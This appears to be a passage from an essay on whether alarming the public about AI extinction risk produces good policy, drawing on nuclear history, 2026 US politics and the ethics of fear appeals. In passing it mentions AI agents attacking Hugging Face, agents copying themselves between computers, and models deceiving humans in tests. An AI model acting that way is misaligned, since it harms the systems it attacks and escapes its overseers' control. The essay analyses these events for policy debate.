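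A drama based on a real incident could partly avoid this. When Engagious tested scripts about AI in summer 2026, its focus groups took the danger more seriously after hearing how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But that attack killed nobody, so a faithful film about it would have lower stakes than *Chernobyl*. Adding deaths for excitement would invite the objections Davies and Wellerstein made to the series. Wellerstein worried most about false claims that could affect how people behave in a real emergency, such as the idea that a man exposed to radiation remains dangerous to his wife after he has washed. An AI film could do similar harm if it taught people to watch for a robot with a gun when the real danger was an agent copying itself between computers.

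The weak effects of *The Day After* on attitudes may understate what a good film about AI would do. By 1983 nearly everybody accepted that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, so the film had few people left to convince of its central claim. Many people still doubt that AI could cause human extinction, and a film that made this believable could change more minds.

Nuclear power is a better guide than nuclear war to how opinion on AI might change in the years after a film. People get electricity from reactors and help with their work from chatbots, but nobody benefits from a nuclear war. Opinion on nuclear power recovered after Fukushima, and in the United States it has tended to rise when energy was expensive. Long after people have forgotten a film, their opinion of AI may similarly depend on whether they find it useful and whether it has taken their jobs.

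Advocates also can't control whom viewers blame. Mazin wanted *Chernobyl* to make people think about lies in general, but viewers can easily think only about the Soviet Union. Similarly, a film about one reckless AI company could leave viewers confident in its more respectable competitors, which would help those companies but not advocates who believe the whole race is unsafe.

Stories about AI have already reached people in power. At Camp David in the summer of 2023, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI takes control of the world's computer systems. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about. That October, Biden signed his executive order on AI. Like Reagan, he was already concerned before he saw the film. The White House had summoned the heads of the leading AI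 companies in May, two months before it opened.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published online in April 2025, describes month by month how an AI company automates its own research. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. Vice-President JD Vance said in an interview that May that he had read it. He did not become an advocate of regulation, and the administration continued to oppose state laws on AI. The scenario also reached a wide audience online, but views and downloads don't measure what those people believed before or afterwards.

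*AI 2027* has a year in its title, which creates a risk that no nuclear drama faced. *The Day After* gave no date for its war, so nobody could say in 1985 that the war was overdue. Kokotajlo and his colleagues explained that they were uncertain about the timing and that events could easily take longer. But if 2027 ends without the events they describe, many people who never read that explanation will remember the title as a failed prediction.

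## How public concern reaches policy, and what policy results

Public worry about AI makes people safer only if it changes what companies and governments do. Advocates who want to alarm the public assume that legislators will notice and that good rules will follow. Political scientists have studied the first assumption for decades, and their findings give it some support, with large exceptions.

### Why salience matters

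In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider argued that the result of a political fight depends on who joins it. The side that is winning wants to keep the fight private, while the losing side has reason to bring in more people. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper applied a similar idea to business by comparing corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Company managers mostly got the rules they wanted, because voters found the subject dull and politicians relied on managers for expertise. Managers had a harder time over executive pay, which angered voters.

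A law on testing AI models creates the same political incentives as a takeover rule. It could cost each company a lot, so the companies hire lobbyists. Everyone shares the benefit, so few voters have a reason to read the bill. A senator who sides with the companies loses nothing if voters aren't paying attention. If AI rises high enough among voters' concerns, an opponent can run advertisements about that vote, and the senator has to weigh the companies' support against the votes he or she may lose.

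California's first big AI safety bill fits the theory that companies have more influence over policy when few people are watching. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. Polls found that most Californians liked the idea, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His stated reason was that the bill judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. We can't tell from this episode whether he would have signed SB 1047 if more voters had cared.

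Paul Burstein reviewed the research in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) and found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases studied, and affected it more when the issue was salient. But in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States and found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no effect after accounting for the wishes of the rich and of organised groups. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class agree about most proposals, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes legislators followed.

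Public concern doesn't guarantee a law, however. After a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Connecticut in December 2012, around nine in ten Americans told pollsters they wanted background checks on more gun sales. A bill to require these checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of what it needed. Opponents of gun control were fewer, but senators knew that many of them voted on that issue alone.

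Public attention also fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described how people usually discover a problem with alarm, realise how much it would cost to solve, and gradually lose interest. Advocates therefore need to have a bill ready when the public becomes alarmed. Politicians who feel pressure to do something about AI can also relieve it with little effort by holding a hearing or setting up a task force.

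### Public campaigns or quiet persuasion

PauseAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares all want to mobilise the public. They seek a halt that the companies would fight, and they don't expect a briefing to be enough to persuade officials to impose one. Trippenbach and colleagues also want a mass campaign, but about jobs and children. They argue that worry over everyday harms would raise AI's political salience and create "policy demand" for measures against the larger risks as well. It is doubtful that this demand would extend to the larger risks, because a legislature can respond to worry about jobs by retraining call-centre workers, without inspecting AI laboratories.

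Other organisations focus mainly on officials. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, advises governments and trains people to work on AI policy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technical specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. This approach suits questions that voters can't judge, such as what a test for dangerous abilities should measure.

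Persuading officials privately has produced one large success. In 2023, when very few British voters would have named AI as a problem, researchers and advisers persuaded ministers directly, and Rishi Sunak's government set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models. But Sunak acted in the months after the CAIS statement had put the word "extinction" on British front pages, so this was not purely the result of private work.

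Few voters have heard of the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, which President Biden's administration created and President Trump's has since renamed twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. No voters marched to protest the renaming. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, members of the new Congress are likely to ask how the agency's mission has changed and how staff changes have affected its capacity. An advocate of public campaigns could fairly argue that an institution without public support survives only while the officials in power favor it.

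The two approaches can help each other. When Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022, Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became slightly more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder group. Something similar may happen with AI. When two legislators proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised them for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. His group's proposals look more moderate beside a ban. The risk is that voters and officials will stop distinguishing between the two kinds of group and reject both.

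### Worried majorities and small crowds

About 300 people joined the London march of February 2026. That march was still SmarterArticles' main evidence in October, when it asked why a public that feared extinction had not acted. London's protests have grown since then. Campaigners gathered outside Downing Street in the week after Evan Hubinger gave his estimate, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts a PauseAI rally on 21 November at around 1,000 people, while Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* mentions only hundreds. Hundreds more marched with Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug on 5 December, but against data centres as well as unregulated AI.

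If the higher figure is right, PauseAI's crowd more than tripled in nine months. It was still tiny for a country where most people tell pollsters they are worried.

Voters' priorities show the same gap. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, collected the polls just before the American midterm elections. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote, while 22 per cent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 per cent picked AI as the country's most important problem. Six weeks earlier, 63 per cent of Americans had said they saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

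A small number of voters can still matter in a close race. If one voter in 200 switches candidates over AI, all in the same direction, the margin moves by one percentage point. Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign groups for AI safety, makes this argument. Hashim and colleagues compare AI with guns and abortion, which have rarely been top issues for most voters but have swung elections. AI is currently a weaker electoral issue than this comparison suggests, because opponents of abortion spent decades building churches, newsletters and local committees into a movement, and nobody has done that for AI safety.

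Campaign professionals treated AI as an issue that changes votes. The Democrats' committee for House races mentioned AI or data centres in its advice on almost half of the key contests. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. But the committee's advice focused on attacking Republicans who had backed tax breaks for data centres.

Merchant (2026) reports in *A generative election* that voters also decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres in November, and chose to restrict or ban the centres in all but one. So the public did mobilise over AI in 2026, in places where a company wanted to build nearby and a vote could stop it.

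### The bill to ban superintelligence

The boldest proposal in Congress was a bill published on 23 September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would have to show the department their plans before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

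Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily acquire such abilities. A second definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first is much broader than Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, since it requires only that a system equal people. Models on sale in 2026 already match people at many mental tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers them. Roll Call reports that the bill would also forbid "precursor characteristics" such as the capacity to deceive humans, which current models have shown in tests.

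Some employees of the leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on far milder rules. Casar acknowledged the objection that an American pause without an international agreement would leave other countries free to continue. The bill would require the State Department to seek such an agreement, but the pause would not depend on one.

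### What the companies and the states did

The companies had made their own proposals two weeks earlier. After Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow its pace and promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Demis Hassabis said that "the direction is correct". None of them promised to slow down alone. Grech (2026) noted in *Dario Is Right* that Altman and Musk went silent after Trump rejected the idea. By late October, Daniel Kokotajlo had complained that Amodei should lead instead of waiting for others. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

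Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Public promises constrain companies a little more than he allows, because a company can get into legal trouble for breaking one. WilmerHale advises its clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress and state attorneys general. Companies that take this advice may promise less.

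States had already gone further than the federal government. In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bigger plans the state had by November, which included proposals for emergency shutdowns and for independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

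Republican leaders in Washington had wanted to override such state laws. Rijo (2026) judges in *Democrats win Congress* that the elections upended that plan. The latest draft of the FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill on advanced AI, would set a minimum standard.

### Campaign money

According to the theory of quiet politics, the AI industry's money should have the most influence when voters are paying little attention. The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to discourage AI regulation. Super PACs are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, and this one began with more than $100 million from backers such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

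Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group had spent $28.4 million by mid-October. The largest expense they describe was $8.2 million to oppose Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Bores lost his primary, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and the group raised nothing in the third quarter. It even gave $200,000 to support a Republican who co-sponsored a bill for an AI kill switch.

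Money for AI safety grew over the same months. Guardrails Alliance reported $1.65 million in new donations, another group announced $4 million in spending, and Public First, a safety group that Anthropic backs (not the polling firm of that name), gave $3 million more to help Scott Wiener. Hashim and Irwin conclude that the safety coalition was willing to outspend its opponents, but the sums they list, which cover only the latest reports, total less than $9 million and don't establish that. *Transformer* also favours regulation, and its reporting had helped to set off the protest by OpenAI's staff. Still, an industry group that starts funding supporters of a kill switch has changed its view of what voters will accept.

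Much of the money on the safety side came from employees of AI companies, and some came from Anthropic. A critic could describe the contest as one part of the industry spending against another, with the public as the audience.

### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. WilmerHale counted 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few still undecided.

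Accounts differ on how much AI influenced the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped shape key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale calls AI a "newly prominent issue" among many factors, and its list of the AI concerns candidates raised includes lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, but not extinction.

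Hashim's reading fits the polls best, since so few voters named AI as their main issue. But AI could have helped Democrats without anyone naming it, by making people angrier about prices or corruption. Researchers could look for this by comparing districts with a planned data centre to similar districts without one. Even a clear result would show little about warnings of extinction, because it would be about data centres.

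A new Congress can change AI policy whether or not AI was the issue that decided the election. WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda in January 2027, with hearings, subpoenas and questions about how companies test their models before release. Hashim goes further, predicting that within months Congress will pass a bill with tough safety standards, and mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models. The bill would need fewer Republican votes than before, and members of both parties have less reason to fear the industry's campaign money.

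Even with 55 senators, Democrats need five Republicans to end debate on a bill. To override a Trump veto, they would need 12 Republicans in the Senate and, on WilmerHale's count, 34 in the House. Hashim thinks that losing so badly might make Trump sign something he would once have refused, but admits that nothing about him is certain. Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, point out that very different kinds of Democrat won, with little consensus on what to pass.

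### What followed the warnings and what they caused

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September and Democrats won Congress eight weeks later, but the timing alone doesn't show that his resignation contributed to their win. The table lists the main events of the autumn with other possible explanations for each.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar announce their ban | 3 September | It came before the warnings |
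| Amodei calls for slower progress | 12 September | Faster AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face, the reasons he gave |
| Newsom speeds up California's oversight law | 18 September | The law already existed, and he may run for president |
| White House sets up a task force on AI risk | By 9 October | The summer's incidents and talks with China |
| Voters restrict data centres in more than 30 places | 3 November | Electricity bills and local objections |
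| Democrats win Congress | 3 November | The economy and Trump's unpopularity |
| About 1,000 people join a PauseAI rally | 21 November | New reports that AI was speeding up AI research |

The first row is the most useful because it shows that the idea for the boldest bill did not come from the warnings. According to SmarterArticles, Sanders and Casar announced their plan five days before Coxon posted anything, though they may have gained support from the warnings.

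Amodei does not mention public pressure among his reasons for slowing down, but chief executives seldom do. He published only days after two of his own researchers said publicly that they feared for the world, though he may have written much of the essay before then. His account is believable, but it does not rule out that public pressure influenced him.

The task force is the most surprising event on the list, because Trump had called the danger a hoax in mid-September. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported on 9 October that the White House had unveiled a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting it commissioned a report on the risks of AI, including loss of control. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, had argued that his position would hurt him, citing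 a poll in which 65 per cent of swing voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. If Trump feared those voters, he might well have set up the task force as an easy response to the issue's salience.

The better argument that the warnings had an effect is based on timing. No new accident happened in the second week of September, yet Janssen (2026), in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, found politicians demanding immediate action within three days, and possible presidential candidates hurried out plans over the next two weeks. The summer's incidents had already given politicians a reason to act for weeks, so the warnings probably determined when they spoke, and perhaps how many did. Nothing published so far ties the election results to what Coxon or Hubinger wrote.

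### Three Mile Island

A campaign can succeed at every step described so far and still produce a bad law. The usual example is American nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at a reactor in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Confusing instruments led the operators to reduce the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The building around the reactor held in nearly all the radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that the two million people nearby received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray delivers. Most later studies found no clear effect on their health, though a few researchers dispute that.

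The public reaction was out of proportion to the radiation dose. The plant's owners said there was no danger of a meltdown, but federal officials later said there might be. About 140,000 people left the area. In the first week, the accident took up 40 per cent of the television networks' evening news. Before the accident, about 60 per cent of Americans supported building more reactors and 30 per cent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, each side had about 45 per cent.

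President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission, which blamed poor training and a regulator that had focused so much on equipment that it neglected the people running it. The NRC stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year, then required better training, clearer control rooms and evacuation plans. The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff inspected and graded every plant.

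Plants became safer by most measures. Around 1980, American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year each, and by the late 1990s they averaged fewer than one. No American power reactor has melted down since. The industry's own inspectors, rather than the government's, may deserve part of the credit. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that utilities policed one another because they had learned that an accident at one plant would hurt them all. Amodei reasons similarly when he writes that every leading AI company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

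The case against the new rules is that they hindered reactor construction. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that reactors under construction at the time of the accident typically took about twice as long to build as those finished before it, and cost nearly three times as much. Utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years.

But the nuclear industry was already in trouble before the accident at Three Mile Island. Costs had been climbing since the late 1960s, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. Utilities ordered about a dozen reactors between 1975 and 1978 and later cancelled all of them. The accident made the decline steeper and a recovery much less likely, but nobody can say precisely how many reactors it prevented.

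Each reactor that a coal plant replaced had a price in lives. A reactor of 1,000 megawatts, running at 60 per cent of its capacity as was typical then, produces about 5.3 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from coal power in Europe killed about 24.5 people per terawatt-hour:

deaths from replacing one reactor with coal = 5.3 × 24.5 ≈ 130 a year

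Their uncertainty range was wide, from about 30 to 500 deaths on the same calculation. For nuclear power, they estimated about 0.05 deaths per terawatt-hour, or less than one death a year. In a 2017 study, Edson Severnini examined what happened when the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two large nuclear plants in 1985, after regulators tightened their inspections, and burned more coal. He found that babies weighed about 5 per cent less at birth in the places where coal pollution rose most. Leaving reactors unbuilt also meant giving up reductions in greenhouse gas emissions. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had avoided 64 billion tonnes of these emissions worldwide since 1971.

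The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had little reason to count deaths from coal smoke in Tennessee. Its job was to prevent nuclear accidents, and the public would have blamed it for an accident but not for those deaths. Public fear strengthens this bias because frightened people watch for only one kind of harm.

Public fear also stops a technology more easily than it improves it. In 1986, Herbert Kitschelt compared antinuclear movements in four countries and found that American campaigners could delay plants at many points, such as in courts and licensing hearings. These delays didn't require anyone to improve a plant's design. French campaigners had few such opportunities, and France went on to get most of its electricity from reactors.

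### What would be the same mistake with AI

The equivalent for AI would be a rule that prevents more benefit than harm, because it restricts the wrong systems or pushes people towards something worse. A legislature might make hospitals wait years for permission to use a diagnostic program while companies keep training far more powerful models for internal use. The rule would look strict and would harm patients, but it would not restrict the systems most likely to escape control. Sanders and Casar's bill partly avoids this by regulating development as well as release, and Casar has said it would not pause all AI. However, its broad definition of superintelligence could still ban ordinary products.

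Local limits on data centres are a closer match to what happened with reactors. Residents can block a building more easily than they can write a testing standard. Goldman Sachs warned after the elections that short-term bans might affect about 45 per cent of planned American expansion. If companies build in another country, the dangerous work continues under a different government. If they can't, computing power becomes scarce, and the leading AI companies may outbid hospitals and universities for what is left. Someone who wants AI to slow down by any means may still welcome the bans, because they at least restrict the computing power that large models need.

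A pause in one country could also let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead. The likelihood depends on how far behind other developers are and whether they would agree to pause too.

Legislators can also make the opposite mistake and write rules for the last accident. Before 1979, nuclear regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the Three Mile Island accident that year came from a small valve. A law that responds to the Hugging Face attack by regulating hacking tools might fail to address whatever goes wrong next.

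### Why people who fear extinction accept more of this risk

Delay has victims even when a rule is well designed. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a law delays it by one year. The delay then costs six million lives, which is a catastrophe by any ordinary standard. With 8.2 billion people alive, the law saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than:

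6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points

For someone who shares Hubinger's view that the risk is at least 10 per cent, removing less than a hundredth of it would be enough to justify the year's delay. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent would need the delay to remove almost three-quarters of it. For someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent, even removing all of it would not justify the delay. These three people could agree about everything that happened after Three Mile Island and still disagree about an AI law, because they disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone, which a reactor accident can't do.

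The calculation counts only people now alive. Anyone who also cares about future generations will accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. The calculation also assumes that delay lowers the risk, which is the hardest part to show. Delay helps if researchers use the time to learn how to control AI, as Amodei hopes, but it does harm if careful companies stop and careless ones catch up. With billions of lives at stake, even a very doubtful claim that a law reduces the risk can seem to justify almost any sacrifice, so the evidence that the law would work deserves at least as much scrutiny as the size of the danger.

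People who favour a strict AI law often argue that a legislature can relax it later, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. That is true, but the nuclear industry did not recover when the public calmed down. Engineers retired, suppliers closed, and the first new American reactors after a long gap in construction ran years late and billions of dollars over budget. Congress could guard against similar lasting damage by making a pause on AI expire after two years unless members vote to renew it. Those most afraid of superintelligence would object that the pause may expire before anyone knows how to control such a system.

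## The ethics of deliberately making people worried

Even an advocate who is sure that public alarm would produce a good AI law has to ask whether it is right to frighten people to get it. Suppose she works on AI safety and thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone. She can tell people what she believes. She can stress some true things and leave out others, for instance by opening every speech with the attack on Hugging Face and never mentioning that it killed nobody. Or she can frighten people in ways that bypass their judgement, such as with a fake live news video of power stations failing across the country.

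Most people would accept an advocate stating a sincere belief, but not spreading fake news. Campaigners spend most of their time choosing what to stress, which is harder to judge.

### When an appeal to fear is manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation. One is to heighten someone's fear of something until she changes her mind. But not every appeal to fear is manipulative, and philosophers disagree about what makes one so.

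Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, which may be too broad. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet works through disgust and may tell a smoker nothing new, but it is not obviously manipulative. Others define manipulation as hidden influence, which leaves out a teenager who openly nags for a phone.

The philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation deals better with fear. He held that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make that person fall short of these standards. By this account, a doctor who frightens a patient about his dangerous heart condition is helping him see his situation, but frightening a healthy patient to sell him a scan is manipulation, even if everything the doctor says is true.

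By this standard, a warning about AI is legitimate if the fear it causes fits the evidence. But experts read the evidence differently. Evan Hubinger puts the risk above 10 per cent, while at least half of the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 said 5 per cent or less. Noggle judges persuaders by their own beliefs, so on his account Hubinger would not be manipulating anyone even if he turned out to be wrong. Other philosophers judge persuaders by the facts, so on their view a sincere warner could be manipulating people without knowing it.

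Michael Klenk offers a sensible middle course. He describes manipulators as negligent because they don't care whether their method shows people good reasons. On this account, an advocate who picks a slogan because it tests well, without asking whether it is accurate, would be manipulating people even if the slogan happened to be true.

Every message also leaves something out. A surgeon can say that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation or that 10 per cent die, and has to mention one of them first. That alone doesn't justify choosing the more persuasive version on purpose, though some people think it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, an advocate can't excuse a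 misleading omission by pointing out that every speech omits something. She should ask whether a reasonable listener would want to know what she left out.

### Could the stakes justify manipulation?

Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. If a captured terrorist has hidden a bomb in a city, an interrogator may surely trick her into revealing where it is. On one common view, manipulation always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it, so the interrogator should still use an honest method if one would work. Someone who expects human extinction might argue that far more than one city is at stake, so a little exaggeration must be acceptable.

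But the interrogator knows there is a bomb and is dealing with the person who hid it, whereas the advocate is uncertain about the danger and would be deceiving voters who have done nothing wrong. Her argument could also be used by anyone who sincerely expects a catastrophe, including people who expect one if the United States slows down and China does not.

Exaggeration can fail even by its own standard, which is whether it works. Suppose it raises the chance of passing a law by 2 percentage points if nobody notices, and lowers it by 10 points if journalists expose it. If *d* is the chance of exposure, exaggerating helps only when:

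2 × (1 − *d*) > 10 × *d*, which means *d* < 1/6, or about 17 per cent

The numbers are invented, but a campaign that reaches millions of people also reaches opponents who will check what it says.

### The case for speaking

People have a claim to know about serious risks that others impose on them. In medicine, this is part of informed consent. A surgeon who conceals a 10 per cent chance of death doesn't have the patient's informed consent, even if the operation is a good idea. Nobody can opt out of the risks of superintelligence, but people who know about them can at least object. Their claim to know would hold even if public concern didn't lead to good policy.

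The duty to speak is strongest for those who create the risk or know most about it. A safety researcher who privately expects a catastrophe but gives cheerful interviews misleads people, because they reasonably take her cheerfulness as evidence that the risk is low. A dentist who has the same fear but doesn't mention it misleads nobody, because people don't look to dentists for evidence about AI.

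Italian courts had to make a similar distinction after the L'Aquila earthquake. In March 2009, after months of small tremors, a civil protection official told a television interviewer that there was no danger and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. A court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter. Appeal judges later cleared the scientists but upheld a reduced sentence for the official who had reassured residents.

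In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) argued that honesty is also the better strategy. He thinks listeners pick up a speaker's attitude, so people who seem ashamed of their fears teach others to find those fears shameful. At one dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

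Soares also blamed timid language for the failure of SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to demand much stronger rules. A friend who helped write the bill thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians saw it as an attempt to burden an ordinary industry, because annual reports were too weak a demand to come from people who expected everyone to die. He admitted that he and his friend had each read the evidence in a way that suited them.

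Soares's main evidence was the praise that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky had received for their forthcoming book. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. These responses are encouraging, but the sample is very small, and most of the elected officials they asked declined to comment. The friend also cautioned that blunt language working in 2025 didn't mean it would have worked in 2023. The response to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 fits Soares's view, because Coxon's posts were blunt and alarmed members of both parties, but the summer's incidents had already made people more receptive.

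Soares's test is whether a speaker has plainly named the main problem, not whether she has "caused them as much concern as you can manage to". Someone who thinks the risk is real but modest would pass by saying so. One commenter objected that treating a disputed belief as obvious makes listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners already believe. Speaking confidently can lead even a sincere person to claim too much. Soares claimed that almost nobody who has studied the subject thinks the danger is really small, but other commenters replied that they knew of informed sceptics who do.

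### Jonas's argument for heeding the worse forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave fear a larger role in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) explains his argument that modern technology has effects that spread across the world, build up and can't be reversed. People recognise what they don't want much sooner than what they do want, so imagining a loss helps them discover what they value. Jonas called this the "heuristics of fear". Above all, he believed that humanity has a duty to go on existing, because without people there would be no responsibility. Nobody may therefore gamble with humanity's existence, even though people may gamble with their own savings. When forecasts about such a risk conflict, Jonas gave priority to "the Bad over the Good Prognosis".

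Jonas thought people foretell doom to prevent it. A review in the Claremont Review of Books quotes his remark that "it would be the height of injustice later to deride the 'alarmists'" because things turned out well. This is a fair defence of people whose warnings helped, but it can't excuse every failed prophecy. Jonas also didn't want fear to paralyse people, and he called it a useful first word in ethics but not the last.

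One objection is that both acting on a warning and ignoring it may carry a terrible forecast. Jonas could answer that humanity would survive the deaths that a delay in AI might cause, but not extinction. However, someone who expects a pause in the United States to let a more careless country build the fatal system faces a forecast of extinction either way, and Jonas's rule can't settle which forecast to follow. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) connects his work with the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty doesn't excuse failing to guard against serious harm. Critics of that principle make the same objection.

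Jonas's rule also needs some minimum probability, or anyone could win an argument by inventing a worse disaster. A commenter on Soares's essay observed that people have learned to ignore claims that a tiny chance deserves attention because the consequences would be huge. Soares replied that people who think the danger is substantial do a lot of damage when they argue this way. An advocate who relies on Jonas still has to show that extinction is a realistic possibility.

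The most serious objection is political. Jonas discussed suspending democracy to save humanity, and some critics accused him of favouring an ecological tyranny. Franzini Tibaldeo reads those passages as provocations about what people must avoid. But Jonas also wondered whether leaders might have to tell something like Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood told for the public's good. Someone can accept his reasons for taking the worse forecast seriously and still insist that voters hear the truth about it.

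### Schneider on being honest and effective

Soares thinks honesty and effectiveness mostly go together. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider found them harder to combine. In 1989 he told the magazine *Discover* that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but also want to prevent disasters. To do that they need media coverage, which pushes them towards "scary scenarios" and away from caveats. He called this a "double ethical bind". He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant "being both".

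Critics often left out that last line, much as headlines left out OpenAI's caveats about GPT-2. Schneider (1996) complained that the economist Julian Simon had even quoted him as telling scientists to consider "stretching the truth", which he had never said. Schneider maintained that he had been criticising soundbites, not recommending exaggeration.

As remedies, Schneider proposed that scientists look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and publish at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. He also urged them to say which probabilities are subjective, and to make clear that science can be used to estimate the odds of a disaster but not to decide what to do about it.

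Suitable metaphors for AI are hard to find. Some advocates compare building it to boarding a plane that many of its engineers think has a one-in-ten chance of crashing. This makes the danger vivid without implying that disaster is certain, but it also suggests that the engineers can calculate the odds from records of earlier crashes. Publishing a longer explanation helps only those who look for it. Most people who see a ten-second clip of the comparison will see nothing else, so the clip has to be fair by itself.

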